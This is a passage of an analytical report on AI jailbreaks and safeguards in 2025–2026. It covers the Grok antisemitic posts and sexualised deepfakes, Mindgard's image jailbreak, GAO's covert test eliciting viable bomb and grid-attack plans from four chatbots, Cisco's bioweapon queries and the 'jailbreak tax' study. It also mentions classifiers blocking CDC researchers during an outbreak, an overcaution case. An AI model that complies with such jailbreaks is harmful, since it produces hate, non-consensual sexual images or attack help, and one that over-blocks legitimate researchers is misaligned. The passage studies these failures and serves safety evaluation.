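Total testing hours, such as OpenAI's 5,000 and Anthropic's 1,736, are also a poor guide unless readers know who did the testing, what the testers asked for and whether they could build on one another's work. In six hours, the UK institute found more than less specialised testers might have found in thousands.

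The institute's tests are better evidence about dangerous misuse than the day-one GPT-5 reports, because they concern material that could help someone do serious damage. But the institute reports its jailbreaks to developers instead of publishing them, although its February paper did make a general method public. The GPT-5 jailbreaks were public immediately but unlocked very little. None of these cases therefore shows a published jailbreak giving the public something both new and dangerous. The hours the institute needed do suggest that a capable group could find such a jailbreak itself, at least for cyberattacks.

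### Which developers and which harms

Protection varies greatly between companies. The UK institute, which doesn't name the systems it compared, found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent ones, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others on the same subject. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into safeguards and which of its models it chooses to protect.

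More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Protection can vary even within one family of models. OpenAI runs its newest type of classifier on GPT-5.6 Sol and the mid-priced Terra, but not on Luna, the cheapest.

How long safeguards hold also varies by subject. On a single model, the institute needed much more time to break the safeguards against biological misuse than those against other malicious requests. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also did better on biology, catching 94.8% of high-risk cases compared with 80.6% for cyber. Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software, so it is harder to block attackers without also blocking defenders.

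Developers guard less heavily against hateful and violent text than against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The real-time monitors that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 cover those three subjects. The classifiers that Anthropic added for Fable 5 cover them too, along with attempts to copy the model or use it to build rival AI systems. For a racist tirade or a gory story, developers rely mostly on the model's trained refusals, backed by more general monitoring and account bans.

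OpenAI tests those refusals with difficult requests based on real conversations, with the outer safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided prohibited output 98.2% of the time for hate and 96.2% for extremism. For gore, meaning gratuitously graphic text but not help with committing violence, the rate was 70.8%, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. Terra and Luna scored 60.0% and 58.5% on gore. These requests are much harder than ordinary ones, so the failure rates are a poor estimate of how often a typical user sees prohibited output.

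The scores can also change because the test changes. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for hate and 82.2% for harassment, and attributed the hate score to translation requests that its policy allows. By July it had merged the two categories, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the combined category. The model itself is unlikely to have improved that much in under three months.

OpenAI forecasts that, in everyday use and without other safeguards, about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the company's harassment rules. At a billion replies a day, that would be 86,000, presumably most of them without a jailbreak.

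Putting weapons first is sensible because the possible harm is much worse. Requests about weapons are also easier to block without false positives because the subject has few legitimate uses, whereas novelists, historians and content moderators all have good reasons to ask about hatred and violence. But strong biological safeguards don't help people who are being harassed. A harasser may need only one usable reply, and a narrow jailbreak is enough to get it.

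## Hateful, sexual and violent output: Grok and ChatGPT, 2025–2026

Harassers don't need a jailbreak if a model will do what they ask. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, twice produced harmful material without one. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, and the following winter it made sexualised images of real people from their photos. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT produced violent and sexual images in a third incident, which did involve a jailbreak.

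### Grok's antisemitic posts

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging its account, and it usually answers in a short public post. Everyone reading the thread can therefore see a bad answer, whereas most chatbots show their answers only to the person who asked.

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. The company told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek's article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On July 8, Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", it named Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

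xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. xAI had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the faulty version stayed up for roughly three hours or more after that.

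This explanation is plausible because the weekend instructions had been in place for at least a day before the worst posts, while the old lines had returned only hours before them. But both sets of instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a coding accident rather than a policy it had chosen and published.

xAI had weakened Grok's safeguards itself, so the incident was not really a jailbreak. The company's own investigation found that its instructions had steered Grok into going along with hateful threads. Musk's explanation on July 9 made it sound more like a jailbreak: he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Some users were certainly baiting Grok, but with the safeguards weakened, ordinary provocation was enough, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

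xAI also seems to have done little to screen Grok's posts before they reached the public. On the evening of July 8, the company announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A working filter of that kind would have caught many of the posts from earlier that day.

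xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. The July update got through anyway. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

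Grok's posts mainly harmed Jews, because they spread slander about them to a large audience. It is hard to say how much the posts added to the antisemitism that people already post on X. Publicity about a bypass did no further harm, since there was no method to publish. Complaints about the posts probably got Grok switched off sooner.

### How Turkey and Poland reacted

Turkey and Poland reacted on July 9, mainly to insults against their own politicians. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after prosecutors accused it of insulting President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values. The case rested on about 50 posts, according to a legal scholar cited in Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A Turkish minister threatened to ban Grok entirely if necessary. Turkey later blocked Grok's whole X account,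 according to IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, though many people there use software that gets round such blocks. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's offensive comments about politicians including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported.

Turkey's reaction is a poor guide to how much harm Grok did. Insulting the president is a crime there, punishable by up to four years in prison, so even a chatbot with excellent safeguards against hate speech could break the law. Critics also accuse the government of using its internet laws to stifle dissent.

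### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025, X users began using short prompts to make Grok undress people in photos. Ordinary photos from the internet were enough, and the people in them included private women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) describes some of the generated images as showing children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

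The practice spread easily because Grok answers in public, so anyone who saw a request and the resulting image in a thread could copy the request. Users of the 2023 DAN prompts had to find the text first and paste it in. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that on January 7, 2026, Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and minors.

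X initially put the responsibility on users. At the start of January its safety account warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users deserve much of the blame, but punishing them comes too late for the person in the picture, because the image already exists and may be public.

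None of this required a jailbreak. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it explicitly that the people shown had not consented. Users trying to trick a safeguard would have hidden the lack of consent.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X's three annual risk reports under EU law did not mention Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence about motive, since a disorganised company might also neglect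 safety.

### How many images there were

Vergnolle, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse with Grok. "At least" is too confident, because the number is an estimate, not a count of images that police or courts have examined. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have made 2,300 such images.

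The research group AI Forensics based another study on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok, starting on December 25, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Studying public posts is a sensible way to find out what people were asking for on X, but it leaves out whatever they made privately in the standalone Grok service, so it can't give a total.

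In mid-January, X announced measures to stop people from making intimate images of others with the Grok account. However, Grok would stop "undressing" real people only in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). If X applies this limit based on the user's location, a user in a country without such a law can still make an intimate image of a woman in Britain.

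### The regulators' cases

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect British users. X met the deadline, and on January 12 Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. Three days later, the regulator welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26, and the UK's data protection regulator followed on February 3. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January.

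British law treated the same image differently depending on where Grok produced it. The Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another, including images on X. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore announced in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. For users, however, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, became unlawful in the UK on February 6.

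By October 14 Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case, which had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom is still deciding whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. If it decides that X did not, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

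The News International reported that X had met its agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly, but that Ofcom was still worried about how the platform handles illegal hate and terrorist material. In September, the regulator had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images in place.

The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December, when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case makes this a reasonable question, because X restricted the tool within about ten days of Ofcom's first message, whereas the formal investigations had run for months without a penalty. The prospect of punishment, together with pressure from the UK government and campaigners, seems to have achieved more than the legal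 process has so far, but that prospect only influences a company that expects a penalty eventually.

### The violent and sexual ChatGPT images

In early May 2026 the British security company Mindgard examined a popular prompt for getting strange, funny pictures from ChatGPT. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the same prompt with a word or two changed produced images of torture, mutilation and sexual abuse, though the researchers had not asked for those subjects.

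The affected model was GPT-5.4. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) calls it the latest version, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) correctly describes it as the second most recent version.

This was a jailbreak, since OpenAI prohibits such images and has safeguards that should have blocked them. Mindgard calls the prompt a "skeleton key" because versions of it also worked on other companies' image generators, but working across generators doesn't by itself make it a universal jailbreak. In Mindgard's examples, the prompt left the subject of the disturbing pictures largely to the model, so it is less useful to someone who wants a particular image of a particular person.

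Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and got an automated reply, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers heard nothing more until the BBC contacted the company. OpenAI then said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The BBC published its story in June.

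Mindgard soon got around the fix with another small change to the wording, which produced the same kind of image. In a post on July 14, it said it was still waiting for a satisfactory repair. Its researchers suspect that OpenAI added a simple classifier for the known prompt without changing the model's underlying tendency to produce such images. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence. In November 2023, OpenAI had likewise blocked known jailbreak prompts while reworded ones kept getting through. A check on the finished picture should not depend much on how the user phrased the request, so OpenAI's image checks either missed some very graphic pictures or did not run on them.

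Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from alarming results, but OpenAI acted on the report, which suggests that OpenAI accepted the basic finding.

### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard found on June 11 that the prompt also worked on Grok and reported it the next day. It again received an automated response, and published its findings 32 days later. The jailbreak still worked for Mindgard on the weekend before publication, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both results can be accurate if the jailbreak works only some of the time. Without an attack success rate, it is hard to tell how many attempts an ordinary user would need.

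ChatGPT's pictures looked like crime-scene photographs, while Grok's resembled horror films and glossy magazine nudes. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested to Axios that the models' training material might explain the difference. If so, a more permissive company doesn't necessarily have the worse model once someone gets past the safeguards.

Whether an image counts as the product of a jailbreak also depends partly on what the developer permits. Grok's terms of service warn users that suggestive requests may lead to sexual or violent responses. OpenAI prohibits erotic images in most contexts, and in early spring it postponed a planned "adult mode" that would have allowed erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The same nude picture of an invented person could therefore be a serious failure for OpenAI and a foreseeable result for Grok's developer. Neither company could defend the images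 of sexual violence as a foreseeable result.

These images most directly harmed the people who saw them. A user who wanted a joke might have been upset by a picture of a murder, though most people who used Mindgard's version would have known roughly what to expect. Garraghan told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make fake images of real people. That would be much worse, but the examples in Mindgard's post do not identify any real person, so they do not show that this adaptation works.

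Publishing the findings probably added little danger. The harmless version of the prompt was already popular, and ordinary users could have found the harmful one by accident by changing a word. Press attention also led to the only fix that OpenAI announced. The coverage may have sent some curious people looking for the prompt while that fix was still easy to bypass, but they would mostly have gained unpleasant pictures of invented people.

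### What AI adds to abuse that people can already produce

There is little reason to worry about a chat model writing a single hateful message that the user then posts under his own name, because people can write such messages themselves. The same argument can be made about the early DAN prompts.

The argument that people could write such posts themselves is less convincing when a machine writes in bulk or publishes its own replies. During the 16 hours that xAI's faulty update was live, Grok could answer many people at once, and its posts carried the authority of a product that Musk advertised as "truth-seeking". A hostile user would have had neither advantage. But the case does not show how large the effect was. The 50 posts counted in Turkey are only those that the authorities chose to act on, and one person could have written that many insults to the president in an afternoon.

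In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely produced hateful text even with its outer safeguards switched off. But such tests only measure how a model behaves under the instructions it has at the time. A perfect score for Grok in June 2025 would not have ruled out its hateful output in July, because xAI changed its instructions in between.

A convincing fake nude of a real person used to require skill with editing software. AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time involved, Garraghan told Axios. If a competent editor needed an hour for each picture, the 23,000 images of children estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate would have taken one person more than 11 years of full-time work. Grok's users made them over a single winter. The person in the picture suffers whether or not viewers believe it is real, and she can't avoid the harm by not using the chatbot.

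Specialised "nudifier" tools already offered this ability before Grok did, and Ofcom had fined one such site for lacking proper age checks before it opened the case against X. Grok made the images more convenient to create and gave them an audience. It was built into a social network that people already used, next to the photos, and it posted the results where the victim and her acquaintances could see them. This gave harassers real help, even if a determined one could have made the same image elsewhere.

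*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 audit of the European Parliament, gives some idea of who is affected by sexual deepfakes in general. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or inappropriate candid photos. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to such material. By these figures, women were more than 15 times as likely to be affected as men.

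However, "affected" covers several kinds of result. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on the sites, which is about 3% of the women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier tool. Such a page invites abuse and is frightening in itself, but it doesn't prove that anyone has made an image. Some of the other results were search entries for pages that may never have contained an image. But a search by name misses unlabelled pictures, so the true number of women with fake images online could well be higher than eight.

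Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, that aren't subject to the EU's strongest duties. Better safeguards on Grok and ChatGPT would make this kind of abuse less convenient and keep much of it away from large audiences, but they wouldn't affect a small site running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

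## Attack planning: the US audit office's test and the evidence of real use

Unlike hateful or sexual output, which can do damage as soon as someone sees it, an attack plan hurts nobody until someone carries it out. Its danger depends on whether it would work and whether the user could have made it without help. In spring 2026 the US government's audit office got four popular chatbots to plan attacks and then checked the plans with experts.

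### Four chatbots and two hypothetical attacks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress and usually reviews the work of federal agencies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and damage the economy. GAO finished its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), in October and released it on November 18.

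With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies did not know about the tests. Investigators tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and GAO has not disclosed which chatbot produced which plan.

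GAO met resistance from all four chatbots at some point, in the form of a refusal, removed information or a suspended account. It got past these safeguards with what it calls common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. Both chatbots in the bomb scenario explained how to make and set off a device, proposed a specific building, date and time, and suggested ways to avoid police attention. The other two named particular electrical substations as targets, and one proposed using a drone and the other firearms.

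GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one put roads in the wrong places, and that in another case investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker could discover such errors by visiting the site, as GAO did, but a beginner would find it much harder to notice an error in bomb instructions.

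GAO described the danger, as Hassan had asked, and made no recommendations to Congress. It warned that misuse of chatbots is a growing risk to national and economic security. It expects the companies to keep refining their safeguards. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks.

### What the test shows about safeguards

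GAO succeeded with all four chatbots, which is unlikely to be luck. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of working, all four would work about 6% of the time. But one run per chatbot is far too little to rank them, especially as they had different tasks, so Anthropic was right to object to comparing the models.

GAO's investigators used techniques that were already in circulation, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's seven-hour test required a new universal jailbreak. In that respect, GAO's result is worse for the developers. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a shooting at a substation is outside the fields that developers' strongest classifiers cover. An old public jailbreak may therefore still be very useful to someone who wants to plan an attack with ordinary weapons.

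Walsh also described a conversation with one of the companies about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company's representatives said that a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Those categories cover all the prompts, yet GAO says it also got harmful answers. Perhaps the company was rounding, and the harmful answers were a small remainder. Or perhaps GAO assembled part of its plan from answers that looked harmless individually. That would be harder to prevent, because a classifier that checks each exchange separately would find nothing to block.

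Either way, the company's own count implies about 100 refusals. If they all came from one account, the company's monitoring staff should have had plenty of warning. Walsh told FedScoop that the company's breakdown was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that the investigators got what they wanted anyway.

Anthropic told GAO that it doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. This is very likely true, since several new models came out in the meantime, but the same techniques may still work on newer models. GAO could easily check by repeating its tests.

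### What the chatbots added

GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information in the plans "wasn't new". In its view, the chatbots added speed by putting the information together within hours instead of weeks or months.

Saving an attacker weeks of work can matter even if every fact is in a library. Many people who fantasise about an attack presumably give up when the research gets tedious, and a long search gives relatives and the police more time to notice. Hassan told reporters that a terrorist could now get a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. That fairly describes what GAO obtained, but it leaves out the mistakes.

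However, GAO's description of its method mentions no comparison group, such as investigators who tried to make the same plans with a search engine, so "weeks or months" looks like a judgment rather than a measurement. The UK institute's virus-recovery study is better evidence of uplift because it had a comparison group. GAO's investigators are also professional researchers, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A less experienced attacker might take much longer or fail to recognise a bad answer.

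GAO's publication probably helped nobody plan an attack, because it withheld the prompts, the instructions and the names linking each chatbot to its results. Readers learned that common techniques work on popular chatbots, which visitors to jailbreak forums already knew.

### Cisco's questions about biological weapons

Developers put most of their safeguard effort into biology, yet a July 2026 test seems to show those safeguards failing almost immediately. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. Attack success rates reached 88%. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the test from a Wall Street Journal report.

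That figure is the highest rate, so the typical rate was lower, perhaps much lower. "Information about biological weapons" can range from the history of a Cold War programme to laboratory instructions. Cisco probably counted much milder answers as successes than Anthropic did in its January test. If Cisco's researchers had been getting detailed instructions in five turns, the UK institute's specialists probably would not have needed seven hours.

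The Cisco result still matters because OpenAI rates both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Several mild answers can add up to useful help, as they may have done in GAO's test.

Constantin reports that the same safeguards in Claude also blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who urgently needed answers during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Blocking such researchers can do far more harm than blocking a hobbyist. Tightening the classifiers until they block Cisco's questions would probably produce more false positives of this kind.

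### Attackers who consulted chatbots

GAO and Cisco did not intend to hurt anyone. Real attackers have also used chatbots, but the best-documented cases look quite different from these tests.

In February 2026 a school shooting in Canada left eight people dead and 25 injured. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI had banned her for breaking its usage policies, but she opened a second account and kept talking to the chatbot before the attack, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. OpenAI's staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it because it did not see "credible and imminent planning" in her messages. After the attack it promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards.

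She got round the developer's ban without using a jailbreak. A ban only works if the developer recognises the person when she comes back, and anyone with another email address can try to return. Improving the model's refusals would not have fixed that. A lower threshold for calling the police might have helped more, though it would also mean reporting many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

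ABC News, citing the authorities, reports that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida as well as Canada. In Finland, a 16-year-old stabbed three 14-year-old pupils at his school in May 2025, after researching the attack on ChatGPT for nearly four months. The press accounts of these two cases don't mention a jailbreak. The attackers may have asked only questions that the chatbot would answer without one.

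In a November and December 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, testers posed as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The ten chatbots tested gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in 100%. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

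Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. If the average weighted all ten chatbots equally, the other nine did so only about 5% of the time. Their safeguards were weak, so a jailbreak would have made little difference.

But "actionable assistance" is a loose standard. ChatGPT's help included campus maps, which most schools put on their own websites. Giving a map to someone who has just talked about a school shooting is a serious failure, but it adds little to what he could already find. The 75% figure is stronger evidence that chatbots miss warning signs than that they make attackers more capable.

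Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, ABC News reports. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and biology experts judged some of the replies "dangerously accurate", according to Constantin. Probably few of those people meant to poison anyone, since crime novelists, worried parents and bored teenagers ask about poison too. But accurate answers about poison come closer to giving an attacker real help than a campus map does.

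### Whether the chatbot changed the outcome

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. Such attacks require special knowledge. If Klempner is right, chatbots could be very dangerous, because they offer that knowledge to people who already have the motive.

The documented cases don't yet support this fear. The completed attacks involved guns and a knife, which people have used in schools for decades without technical help. The missile project required expertise, and it failed. This is consistent with chatbots having added little so far, although a handful of cases can't establish that.

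Chat records kept by companies and read by police clearly show that some attackers talked to a chatbot. The evidence that these conversations made a difference is much weaker. If a third of adults used a chatbot regularly, about a third of attackers would have a chat history even if chatbots had no effect on violence, just as most attackers now have a search history. Better evidence would be a record of someone who was stuck on a practical problem, got the solution from a chatbot and used it in the attack. The accounts of the Canadian, Florida and Finnish cases contain nothing like that.

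A chatbot might also affect an attack without supplying any information, and anyone who looks only for instructions would miss this influence. Months of conversation could encourage someone who would otherwise have lost interest, or could calm him down. The Finnish boy's four months of research would be consistent with either effect, or with no effect.

The public record probably undercounts attackers who bypassed safeguards. Investigators can easily trace an attacker who leaves a ChatGPT account full of questions about guns, but they would find much less evidence if the attacker had used a jailbreak on a stolen account or run an open-weight model at home. Even so, if public jailbreaks had been a major help to violent people since 2022, at least a few clear cases should have surfaced by now.

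### Why a successful jailbreak may give a useless answer

An attack success rate measures how often a model complies, and many tests, like those of Shen and colleagues in 2023, don't check whether the answers are correct. A model that complies may still give only generalities, invent details or leave out the hard step of a process.

Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 88 of 100 prohibited questions. If 60% of the answers are correct, and half of the correct ones are detailed enough to act on, only about 26 are usable, though a newspaper would still report an 88% success rate. The person asking also doesn't know which answers are usable. An expert could tell but needs the help least, while a beginner could easily waste months on a wrong answer or injure himself.

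The jailbreak itself can make answers worse. Elaborate jailbreaks surround the real question with other material, which the model has to deal with while working out its reply. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". Papers by Souly and colleagues in 2024 and Nikolić and colleagues in 2025 established the idea. The loss they described was large enough to be reassuring, since a successful jailbreak is less worrying if it makes the model much less capable.

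In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this still holds. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology and laboratory work. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly, without relying on another AI system's assessment.

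Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at maximum length. Haiku often couldn't work out the request in a complicated jailbreak, while the bigger models usually could. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more.

The percentages are relative to each model's normal score. Haiku lost 20.4 percentage points and Opus 7.1, which implies that Haiku fell from very roughly 62% correct to 41%, and Opus from about 92% to 85%. If all the questions had four options, guessing would score 25%, so Haiku lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, and Opus about a tenth.

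A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five sets than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. On four of the five, it came within a few points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5, its immediate predecessor. So an attacker using the average jailbreak lost about one release's worth of capability. The comparison somewhat favors the jailbroken model, because Opus 4.6 used the longer reasoning.

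### How far the new result reaches

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop assuming jailbreaks make strong models meaningfully worse. Their finding is more credible because Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite result. It also agrees with the UK institute's finding on the accuracy of answers from its own universal jailbreaks.

But multiple-choice questions make an attacker's task look easier than it is. The researchers tried ten ways of phrasing each task and kept the best score for every combination of jailbreak and question set. An attacker has no answer key, so he can't tell which phrasing worked best. He also needs the model to produce a method itself, which is harder than picking one from a list.

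Small losses also add up over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row, and a model's chance of getting each one right equals its score on these tests. With 92% accuracy, the chance of getting all ten right is about 43%. With 85%, it is about 20%, less than half as high. People can check their work and try again, so errors matter less in real projects than this calculation implies. Still, the results also suggest that jailbreaks reduce performance more on complex work. The loss was larger on the questions that required the most reasoning (21.8%, averaged over all the models) than on those that mostly required recall (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals by 40% on average.

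One jailbreak in the study, found by an automated search, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by just 2%. The researchers also tried it with 25 harmful biology questions on three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, which let through between 92% and 100% of the exchanges. These rates include any exchange in which the model itself refused, so they may overstate how many harmful answers an attacker would get. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers, and some of those that did reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

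The jailbreak tax therefore still protects against many people who copy an elaborate prompt from a forum, particularly if they use it on a small model or for a long task. It offers almost no protection against a well-resourced group that can search for its own jailbreaks. Publishing a jailbreak found by such a group would be much more serious than publishing another DAN, because people who could never have produced it would be able to use it.

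### Do open-weight models make jailbreaks unimportant?

People often argue that jailbreaks don't matter much, because a person who wants dangerous answers can run an open-weight model without safeguards instead of tricking ChatGPT. He also avoids the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality that jailbreaks can cause, and no company can read his messages or close his account.

The House Homeland Security Committee and a counterterrorism centre of the Department of Homeland Security held a closed briefing where lawmakers could question models stripped of their safeguards. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, told Politico that the models answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. This shows that the models no longer refused such questions, but not that their answers were any good. Building a nuclear bomb is difficult mainly because the material is so hard to get.

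The argument is strongest for things older models can do. GAO ran its tests in April 2026 and published the results seven months later. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. By the time Hassan announced her hearings, an open model could probably do what GAO's four chatbots had done in the spring. Closing the gaps GAO found would make attack planning less convenient, but someone willing to use another model could still get help.

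For the newest capabilities, the argument depends on how long an attacker is willing to wait. Three months is not long, since the Finnish attacker spent more time than that on his research. But the lag varies with the subject and how researchers measure it. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A delay is more useful in that field than in most, because software companies can use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A public jailbreak of the best closed model would remove that head start for as long as it worked. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was partly about the same comparison with what weaker models could already do.

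Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that jailbroken closed models and open models can be closer in capability than they first appear. If an average jailbreak sets a strong model back by about one release, a jailbroken closed model may be only slightly better than the best open model without safeguards, so the open model would be a good substitute. The automated jailbreak, however, barely reduces capability, so the closed model keeps nearly all of its lead and an open model is a poor substitute.

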